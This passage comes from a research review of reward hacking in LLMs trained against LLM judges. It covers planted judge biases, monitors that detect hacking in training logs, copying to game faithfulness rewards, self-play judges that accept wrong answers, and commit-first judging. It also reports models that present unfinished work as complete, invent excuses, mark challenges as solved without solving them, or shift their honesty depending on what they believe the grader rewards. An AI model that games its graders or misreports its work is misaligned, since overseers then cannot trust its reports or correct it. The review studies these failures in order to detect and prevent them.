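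*J*(biased) = *J*(clean) + α*b*,

where α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. Wang and colleagues count a clean score above 0.5 as a success, so the bonus alone was worth as much as the step from nothing to a pass.

The four planted features were particular words, phrases of blessing, explicit praise of the answer, and a particular layout. Self-praise and layout resemble displays of effort. Blessings do not suggest work, so including them tests whether the mechanism depends on what a feature means to a reader.

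The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. Wang and colleagues planted each feature separately in two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions, for a total of eight runs. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures both passed their thresholds: the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

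| Tasks | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

In these six runs, the biased score kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. The other two runs, with blessings on VerInstruct and the layout on HealthBench, showed no hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced those features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them. If one answer in 1,000 contains a blessing, only about one in 250 groups of four answers includes one, and the other groups do nothing to reinforce blessings. Longer training might still have reinforced these features.

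### Which biases a policy finds first

The odds ratio in the table measures how closely a feature accompanied success during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does:

OR = [*P*(*b* | success) / (1 − *P*(*b* | success))] / [*P*(*b* | failure) / (1 − *P*(*b* | failure))].

A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers. With a ratio of 0.53, about 6% of successful answers would contain self-praise if 10% of unsuccessful ones did.

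Features with higher ratios generally led to earlier hacking. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the worked example. Early in training, the policy is still learning the task, and rewarding a successful answer reinforces everything in it. A feature that often appears in successful answers therefore becomes more common as a by-product, while one that tends to appear in failed answers has to overcome the pressure to do the task well.

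The pattern is plausible, but it comes from only six runs. The run with the highest ratio was the third to begin hacking, and the last two to begin both involved self-praise. Something else about self-praise could explain the delay, such as how rarely the model praises itself unprompted. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 in some of the runs did not alter the general pattern, which makes it less likely that the pattern depends on one setting.

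If the explanation is right, the most reasonable effort cues are also the easiest to corrupt, because a policy would learn a judge's preference for them early in training. This inference extends the result beyond the features Wang and colleagues planted, which did not include length or citations.

After hacking began, the planted feature usually spread fast, gaining at least 40% in prevalence over the next 100 steps. The exception was the layout on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words 100% of the time, blessings 98.7%, self-praise 95%, and the layout only 66%. The layout may have spread slowly because it was hard for the model to write. A more capable model would probably not have that difficulty.

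### What the hacking cost

Wang and colleagues then tested the trained models on the skills they were supposed to have learned. They used IFBench, a separate test of following instructions, for the VerInstruct models and HealthBench for the HealthBench models.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
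| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for blessings | – | 43.2 |

All three models that hacked their judges did worse than the one trained with the clean judge. They also did worse than the untrained model at following instructions. The models trained with bonuses for words and blessings still did slightly better than the untrained model on health, so hacking removed most of the benefit of training there.

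A developer who checked only Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where an LLM judge compares pairs of answers, would have chosen the VerInstruct model that had learned to praise itself, which was the worst at following instructions. It scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained with the clean judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may have preferences similar to the ones they planted.

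All of these results depend on biases the researchers planted. CHERRL shows that a policy can find and exploit an unmentioned preference in its judge at the expense of the task. It does not show how often ordinary judges have a preference that strong or consistent. The "clean" judge is also an LLM with its own biases, so the clean score is free only of the planted bias.

### Detecting the change from training logs

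Because Wang and colleagues knew when hacking began, they could test whether a monitor could find the same moment without access to the clean score. Their detection agent receives the rubrics and a log of prompts, answers, training steps and total scores. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses which feature has changed, counts how often that feature appears across the log, and narrows the search to the period when its frequency rose sharply.

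The best version of the agent missed the reference step by a total of 120 steps across the six hacked runs. Most of that came from the layout run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301. The layout spread gradually, and step 383 was within the range of steps that the different thresholds gave. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, missed by 269 steps with Anthropic's Sonnet model and 274 with Opus. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately found no hacking in three of the six runs, and giving them the scores did not help.

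The comparison favours a monitor that looks for change over time. A claim of thoroughness is more notable when it appears in a thousand consecutive answers than in just one. However, all six logs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would mistake an ordinary change in style for hacking. Each log also contained only one planted bias, while an ordinary judge may have several.

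### Hacking without a planted bias

Policies also learn to exploit unintended weaknesses in the reward. In one project, Verma rewarded a model separately for correct formatting and correct answers, and the model earned the formatting reward while getting the problems wrong. Models may invent citations for a similar reason, but Naboulsi's study of invented citations did not vary the reward, so it could not test this.

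In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), models learned to pad their answers even though the checker made no mistakes. Small models had to name the features that settle a decision, and ideally no others. The first version of the reward gave too little weight to leaving out unnecessary features, compared with citing enough of them. Within 25 training steps, the average number of surplus features rose from 0.5 to 2.0, and the share of answers with exactly the right set fell from 58% to 33%. The reward rose by only 0.012.

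*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a model that exploited a similar flaw in a reward meant to discourage invented statutes. The reward was the share of an answer's citations that were genuine. An answer with five genuine citations and five invented ones scores 0.5. Repeating one of the genuine citations another 40 times raises the score to 45 out of 50, or 0.9, without removing any of the invented ones. The model learned to repeat genuine statutes, and its citation reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, while its score for applying the law barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669.

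The researchers had kept this reward on throughout training to see whether the model would exploit it. Their own method, which drops a reward once it stops contributing to the main task, ended with a lower citation reward but better legal work.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B directly on rubric scores raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.51 to 13.58, and that stray strings of symbols appeared in some stories. The researchers regard the repetition as a sign that the model was exploiting the judge's failure to detect it. But the increase is modest, and the measure alone cannot establish that repetition earned the reward. Their alternative, which compares answers in pairs and varies the training over time, lowered the measure to 7.52.

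### Copying instead of writing

The most detailed of these unplanned cases involves systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. Developers want the passages to support every sentence of an answer, so they often reward the share of sentences that a checking model finds supported. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that models trained this way learned to copy from the passages. Copying raises the reward because copied sentences are more likely to be supported. In human labels on one dataset, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves lacked support, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

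If ρ is the share of copied sentences, *s*(own) the share of the model's own sentences with support and *s*(copied) the share of copied ones with support, the reward is

*R* = *s*(own) + ρ(*s*(copied) − *s*(own)).

With the human-labelled rates, a model scores 87.8% if it copies nothing and 98.1% if it copies everything. It can therefore gain about ten points by copying, without becoming more accurate when it uses its own words.

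The table gives results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. An empty sentence, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song, is so uninformative that the checker accepts it from the question alone. Exact match measures agreement with the known answers.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
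| Faithfulness reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

The reward alone nearly doubled copying and cut the average answer to 14 words. Two penalties each discouraged one shortcut but left others open. Penalising copying reduced it, but the model then filled its answers with empty sentences and refused most questions. Penalising drift kept copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and emptier.

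These answers show little sign of effort. The model wrote less because short answers received higher rewards, as happened with the policy that cut its replies to just an opening phrase.

Pham and colleagues also found that GRPO spreads credit too widely within an answer, as it does across an agent's tool calls. It gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences that it adjusted, 75.5% of the well-supported original ones and 58.8% of the empty ones. Because these rates are so similar, training can hardly teach a model which sentences were worth writing.

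The proposed remedy gives each sentence its own credit. A sentence receives credit only if it is not copied, adds information beyond the question, and is supported by the passages. The algorithm then compares each sentence with every other sentence written for that question. In one example, an answer contains a copied sentence, an empty one, and a well-supported original one. GRPO gives all three an advantage of +0.5, while the new method gives the original sentence +1.0 and the other two −1.0.

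Across four models and five collections of questions, the method cut the rate of unsupported original sentences by 38% at the median and produced 46% more supported ones. Two LLM judges that compared whole answers rated the method's answers about equal to those of the untrained models. The judges did not prefer any of the other training methods to no training, even though those methods had all raised the reward. Comparing the trained model with its starting point, using a judge not used in training, therefore revealed a problem that could not be seen from the reward.

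Checking more of an answer against a known solution leaves a policy less to exploit. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a simulated smartphone. Its verifier checks every action that changes something on the phone against a solution prepared by a person. It requires exact matches for details such as identifiers and uses an LLM judge only for flexible text such as the wording of a message. The judge has added checks against hacking.

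On 450 labelled attempts, 99% of those the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those an LLM judge accepted on its own. The published figures imply that the judge accepted about a third of the failed attempts and the verifier fewer than 1%. An agent trained against the judge alone would have been rewarded for many more failed attempts.

### Models that try to appear successful

Developers rarely publish how they grade their leading models during training, so outsiders have to infer causes from behaviour. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two earlier Anthropic models, mostly on tasks that were long, difficult or hard to check. The models often stopped early and presented unfinished work as complete. Their reports tended to list many things done, sometimes with check marks, and to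 play down what was missing.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks, so that a user could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

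Greenblatt calls the general tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the model acts to look as if it has done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. Greenblatt suspects the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training, and does not think the tendency is deliberate sabotage. Suppose a grader can easily spot a failed attempt at a tricky part of a task but does not notice when that part is missing. A model that skips it and says nothing then scores higher than one that tries and visibly fails. In the score formula, silence about the missing part raises *B*.

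The account is detailed, but it mostly reflects one person's experience, and Greenblatt could not observe the training. Greenblatt also says that their own way of using models makes these problems more common, and expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see fewer. One commenter added examples from AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents, where agents marked hacking challenges as completed without solving them and used a chess engine in a tournament between agents. These examples suggest that the problem extends beyond one person's projects, but they don't establish its cause.

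Some of the behaviour may come from limits on length during training more than from trying to impress a grader. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text. Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalised long attempts or cut them off, which would teach a model to finish early. Opus 4.6 was less likely to leave tasks badly incomplete, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to its having five times as much room. A limit on length could explain why a model stops early, but not why it then describes the work as finished.

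### Reflex or pursuit of approval

People who agree that training caused this behaviour still disagree about what the models learned. The models may have learned to work out what a grader will reward and produce it. Or they may have picked up habits, such as ending every report on a confident note, that earned reward in training and now appear whether or not they help.

These possibilities predict different responses to new information. A model trying to win approval should stop overselling once a user makes clear that it is unwelcome, while a model that oversells by reflex should agree with the user and then do it again. Much of what Greenblatt reports looks like reflex. Opus 4.5 often kept stopping early despite strong instructions not to, and it admitted the omissions when asked, which a model trying to appear successful would have reason to avoid.

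In other observations, the behaviour looks more flexible. When Greenblatt added a checklist for the model to complete before stopping, the model kept making excuses, including time limits that did not exist. Greenblatt takes a position between the two views, attributing much of the behaviour to a mix of motives that did well in training rather than to a single coherent aim.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested directly whether training makes a model follow its grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They used checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them further on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one copy's texts, graders reward a certain programming style while the developer prefers the opposite. In the other copy's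 texts, these preferences are reversed.

The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

gap = rate(grader likes it, developer does not) − rate(developer likes it, grader does not).

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. Because both copies read about the same two styles, mentioning a style should not by itself create a gap.

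The gap generally grew as o3's training progressed. When the documents described a conflict between the developer and the user, with no grader involved, the preference stayed small. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to anyone in authority.

The same change appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it could not finish the task without that tool. In another, it faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The early checkpoint behaved much the same whatever it had read about its grader, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

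Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. The gap was 86 points for a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. The method also showed whether a model had been taught to please the user, the grader or the developer.

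This is good evidence that o3 learned something more adaptable than a fixed reflex, because its behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader even though the documents did not reward either style. But the evidence comes from one training run, before the safety training a released model receives, and it concerns programming style and honesty rather than signs of effort. It also does not rule out reflexes in other models. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can hack a reward out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader.

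Another difference is that Højmark and colleagues altered beliefs in the o3 experiment through further training, because a model may distrust claims in its instructions, while Greenblatt altered only the instructions. A model might respond to a deeply held belief about its grader and still keep overselling after a user tells it to stop.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks about as demanding for the models of that time, but thought it very likely that similar ones would persist where even experts struggle to check the work. If poor grading is the cause, improvement should come first where work is easy to check. Lack of ability could produce much the same pattern, since the hardest tasks to check are often the hardest to do. Asking the model what it left out helps distinguish the two explanations, because a model that could not detect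 the gap could not report it, whereas Opus 4.5 named it at once.

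## Judges that answer the question themselves first

Even in grade-school arithmetic, which is easy to check, a model can learn to get wrong answers past a judge that doesn't check them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on word problems while the same model judged its answers without a reference answer.

For each training question, the model wrote four answers and accepted or rejected each one. Preference optimisation then trained it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Researchers call this self-play because the same model writes and judges the answers.

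Zhou measured real accuracy by comparing each final answer with the dataset's solution, a check Zhou calls a hidden anchor. Neither the judge nor the policy had access to those solutions, and the check did not affect the reward, so the policy could not learn to satisfy it.

On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to an average of 94% over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

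Two further tests suggest that the judge's reward was the cause. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that exactly matched the correct one, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's scores did not inflate. A copy of the judge frozen before training accepted 65% of the early wrong answers but 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing.

The wrong answers that got past the judge were shorter after training, and they were usually well structured with a mistake in the arithmetic. The experiment therefore shows that the judge accepted plausible wrong answers, not that it preferred effort in particular. Zhou also ran the experiment with a larger model, Gemma-3-12B. The judge's pass rate rose in three of five runs, and the outputs in those runs became longer, but the extra text may not have helped persuade the judge.

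### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *f* the judge's false-positive rate and *m* its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. The judge's pass rate is

*p* = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the gap between the pass rate and the truth:

*p* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*.

Accepting wrong answers widens the gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy, and rejecting right ones narrows it. Before self-play, the policy's accuracy was 0.209, and the judge accepted 0.964 of the right answers and 0.651 of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would accept about 201 of the 209 right ones and 515 of the 791 wrong ones, for a pass rate of 0.716, which already overstated accuracy by 0.507. In one of the three runs, self-play raised the judge's acceptance of wrong answers to 0.906 and left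 its acceptance of right ones at 0.965, so it barely distinguished between them.

The gap is widest when the judge accepts everything. Then *f* is 1, *m* is 0, and the gap equals 1 − *a*. The table compares this maximum, calculated from accuracy before training, with the gaps Zhou measured after training.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
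|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low and leave room for the gap to grow. When a model is allowed to reason, it gets most of these problems right, and the gap shrinks to 0.086, mainly because there are few wrong answers for the judge to accept. The judge still accepted 54% of those wrong answers.

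A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the gap cannot exceed the current share of wrong answers, whatever the judge does. Zhou describes the ceiling as a falsifiable prediction, but it could fail only if training made the policy less accurate than it was at the start. The more interesting finding is that self-play brought the gap to more than 90% of its ceiling in both runs with suppressed reasoning.

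### Why a panel shares the mistake

Even when judges from three model families had to agree, they accepted a larger share of wrong answers after self-play. Zhou gave the policy's answers to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, neither of which had taken part in the training, and counted an answer as accepted only if both of them and Qwen3-4B accepted it. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before self-play. Afterwards it accepted an average of 65% across the three runs, and 55% in the most favourable one.

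Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers are obviously wrong and half look plausible. Each of three judges accepts 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the plausible ones, or 50% of wrong answers overall. All three judges accept 0.1³ of the obvious errors and 0.9³ of the plausible ones, which averages 36.5%, compared with 12.5% (0.5³) if their mistakes were unrelated. If training teaches the policy to make only plausible errors, all three judges accept 73% of its wrong answers.

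Zhou proves more generally that if every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, a panel that requires unanimity accepts at least as many wrong answers as it would if the judges' errors were unrelated. Majority voting also accepts more wrong answers as they become more plausible.

Shared mistakes explain only part of the panel's 55%. After self-play, the three judges separately accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would still have accepted 47%. The larger problem was that answers trained to convince one judge also became more convincing to the others.

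Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, a larger judge that had no part in the training, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

Panels also lose much of their value without any training against them. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

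independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, and choosing judges from different model families or giving them different styles of prompt did not remove the shared errors.

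A panel can still improve on a lenient judge. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested how well 14 models judged feedback on faulty programs. They typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Letting a minority of judges veto an answer worked better than majority voting. That fits Zhou's results, where the strict panel accepted far fewer wrong answers than Qwen or Gemma alone, but hardly fewer than Llama, its strictest member.

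### Committing to an answer

Zhou next told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject the answer if uncertain. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. In a second version, the judge had to write down its own final answer before comparing, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Gozel (2026) calls this commit-first judging in a follow-up to Zhou's work, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*.

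These two rates come from a subset of 128 questions with roughly 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is about one mistake. But when Zhou hid the policy's answer completely and had the judge solve all 1,319 problems, the judge again accepted about 1% of the wrong answers, and it accepted 97% of the right ones.

Zhou attributes the improvement to shielding the judge from the influence of the answer it is grading. Having more tokens to reason with may also have helped. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while in the Gemma experiment the judge that solved each problem without seeing the answer could reason for up to 2,048. A fairer comparison would give both judges the same token limit.

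Commit-first judging limits mistakes through simple logic. A judge that accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore satisfies

*f* ≤ 1 − *s*,

where *s* is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems, which puts the ceiling at 7%. The measured rate was lower still, because two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem seldom coincide. The 71.9% under the instruction to recompute is about ten times the ceiling, so that judge cannot have been solving the problems independently and accepting only matches.

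The bound assumes that the judge reaches its answer independently of the policy's. Otherwise, its accuracy when working alone doesn't predict its accuracy when it can see the policy's answer. The bound also depends on which problems the judge gets right. Suppose a judge fails 7 problems in 100, and the policy fails all of those too. If the policy fails 80 problems in total, the judge can wrongly accept at most 7 of those 80 answers, or 9%. If the policy fails only 10, the limit rises to 70%. The bound is therefore weakest when the policy is strong and both models struggle with the same hard problems.

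Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, treat every reference-free judge as if it solved the question and compared answers, whether or not anyone tells it to. In their model, the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half, is

½(1 + *c* − ρ),

where *c* is the chance that the judge's own answer is right and ρ is the chance that it makes the policy's mistake when the policy is wrong. A judge that solves 40% of the questions and shares 10% of the policy's mistakes ranks the pair correctly 65% of the time. If it shares 40% of the mistakes, it does no better than a coin. When Chen and colleagues tested real judges, their scores were usable on factual questions and graduate-level science but no better than chance on research mathematics.

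When used as the training reward, the judge that solved each problem before seeing the submitted answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented the inflation, but the policy's arithmetic accuracy stayed roughly flat.

### When the judge cannot solve the problem

Answering first helped less on programming problems. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and had a judge choose among them. When Qwen3-8B was the judge, having it write its own solution first reduced the gap between apparent and tested success from 0.378 to 0.227. When Qwen3-1.7B was the judge, the same step increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637. Most of the small model's own solutions were wrong, so it was usually comparing the programs with a faulty one.

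A much stronger judge can have the same problem. Gozel used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge short Python functions written by Claude Sonnet 5. Each of 12 rounds produced eight programs, and the best two became the starting point for the next round. Half of each program's score came from tests visible to the search and half from the judge. A separate set of hidden tests measured whether the program worked.

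One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In one run, 90 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests, and in another, 93 of the 96 did. The winning program merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the interval from 3 to 4, which do not touch. Opus found the line responsible, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. With commit-first judging, no program in either run scored high but failed the hidden tests.

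On a second task, reading durations written as text, commit-first judging increased the number of highly scored failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted malformed durations, so the search favoured programs with the same fault. In one run, the programs ended at 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same score as the judge's solution.

Gozel suggests testing a judge beforehand by having it solve some of the tasks and running hidden tests on its solutions. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts. The smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three, and as an ordinary judge it had let through only 4 highly scored failures out of 96. Three attempts is a small sample, but it suggests that Opus's success with commit-first judging on this task was partly luck. Opus happened to commit to a correct solution, but on another attempt it could have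 committed to a wrong one and used it as the standard for the entire run.

The other two tasks were too easy for any gap to appear, so the benefit and the harm were each shown on only one task. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, also examined the default judges in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant configurations has the judge commit to an answer first. Nine include an instruction to work through the problem with the candidate's answer in view. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers under a similar instruction.

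### Giving the judge a reference solution

A judge given a correct solution doesn't need to solve the problem. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that those without a reference answer tended to credit wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings. They compared a sample with human judgments, which generally matched the changed verdicts.

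*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured the difference with a newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5. The study used 755 questions about solar-cell research whose answers could be calculated from a database of experiments. Six systems answered the questions, and 20.4% of their answers were correct.

| What Claude Opus 5.5 received | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Estimated accuracy of the systems |
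|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Passages or query results the system had used | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| The correct answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |

The 11.1% is an average, and Opus did much worse on one of the six systems, which could query the database. Without the correct answers, Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong ones. When they also lacked the correct answers, two small judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, accepted 46% and 58% of all wrong answers. Both gave first place to a system that looked nothing up and was right only 4.2% of the time.

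The middle row of the table shows that an accurate overall estimate can hide many wrong judgments. The judge rejects a third of the right answers, and its estimate of 20.8% is almost exactly right only because its errors cancel. In the formula for the gap, the accepted wrong answers add 0.796 × 0.089 and the rejected right answers subtract 0.204 × 0.332, and both products are about 0.07.

The reference has to be correct, so the judge should not write its own for questions it cannot answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with full solutions, which took about an hour each. Without those solutions, LLM judges agreed well with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its agreement with the experts on questions it had got wrong was only 0.16 by Cohen's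 κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using the experts' solutions instead restored most of the lost agreement. Krumdick and colleagues also checked 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

Judges can be strongly swayed by a wrong reference. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) took references used to check the details of tool calls and replaced the correct value with a wrong one. On two of its benchmarks, four judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points. Judges can also err by disregarding a supplied reference when it conflicts with what they have learned, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues describe in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026).

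### Letting the judge reason at length

Having a judge reason before its verdict takes less computation than generating solutions first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 judges with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning made the largest judge, which has 4 billion parameters, about 10 points more accurate at choosing the better of two answers, while using less than twice the computation.

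They also tried to sway that judge by swapping the order of the answers, claiming that most people preferred one, adding irrelevant sentences and so on. The judge was consistent about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without it. In the test closest to a display of effort, another model padded out the worse answer, and the judge scored 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. Reasoning also improved accuracy on ordinary pairs by about the same amount, so the judge may have become better at the questions without gaining any special resistance to length. The benefit doesn't extend to every model, since step-by-step reasoning increased GPT-4o's length bias in Soumik's tests.

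On the hardest chat comparisons, the 4-billion-parameter judge was right 60% of the time unaided, 70% with a reference answer from Claude Sonnet 3.5, and 79% with reasoning. This favors reasoning, although no expert had verified the reference answers.

These figures come from judges that no model was being trained against. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used judges as the reward for open-ended requests, and used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the true preference. Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning eventually hacked it. The training score rose towards the maximum while gpt-oss-120b's ratings fell.

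The best policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving on both measures. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the request and add text vouching for the refusal. The trick also fooled stronger judges, including gpt-oss-120b, and won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Changing the judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop it.

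### Essays and research

An essay has no final answer to match, so commit-first judging does not directly apply. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric instead, but does not test this. Liu and colleagues came close to testing it. They had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each request without seeing any answer, then gave the rubrics to a non-reasoning judge. With the rubrics, the judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more often, but policies still learned to hack it. The judge gave only an overall score, so one that checked each criterion separately might do better.

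Reference solutions can make judging worse when many answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Showing the judges the original article made their complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement, probably because a good summary can include true points that the reference leaves out, and the judge mistakes them for errors. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found something similar on a test of following precise instructions, where a small judge was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

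Experts may not agree on the mark either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam answer scores of 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 considered its omission of one section of the law decisive. Three LLM judges noticed the same omission but treated it as minor, giving the answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6. This is a single answer, but it shows why close agreement among LLM judges is not enough to establish that their marks are right.

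Taking the median score of several judges limits the influence of one unusual judge but doesn't correct errors they share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the median of three LLM judges never beat the best single judge on work scored against rubrics, and was 12.8 points less accurate on one set of essays. The comparison favors the single judge, because the researchers identified the best one using the same answers.

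*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, also takes the median of three judges and gives each judge a reference solution. For every case, the judges also mark three control answers: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The solution to a different case has the length, structure and legal vocabulary of expert work but does not answer the question, so a judge that gives it a high mark is rewarding the appearance of legal analysis.

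## Checking reported work against the record

Even when a task has no reference solution, a grader can still check an agent's report on its own work against the transcript.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, made this comparison for 12 models. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios in which an agent must review a folder of files: planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship. The files always fit within the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so no agent had to skip one for lack of room. The prompts included a request to explain how the agent had scoped its review and gave it no reason to hide anything.

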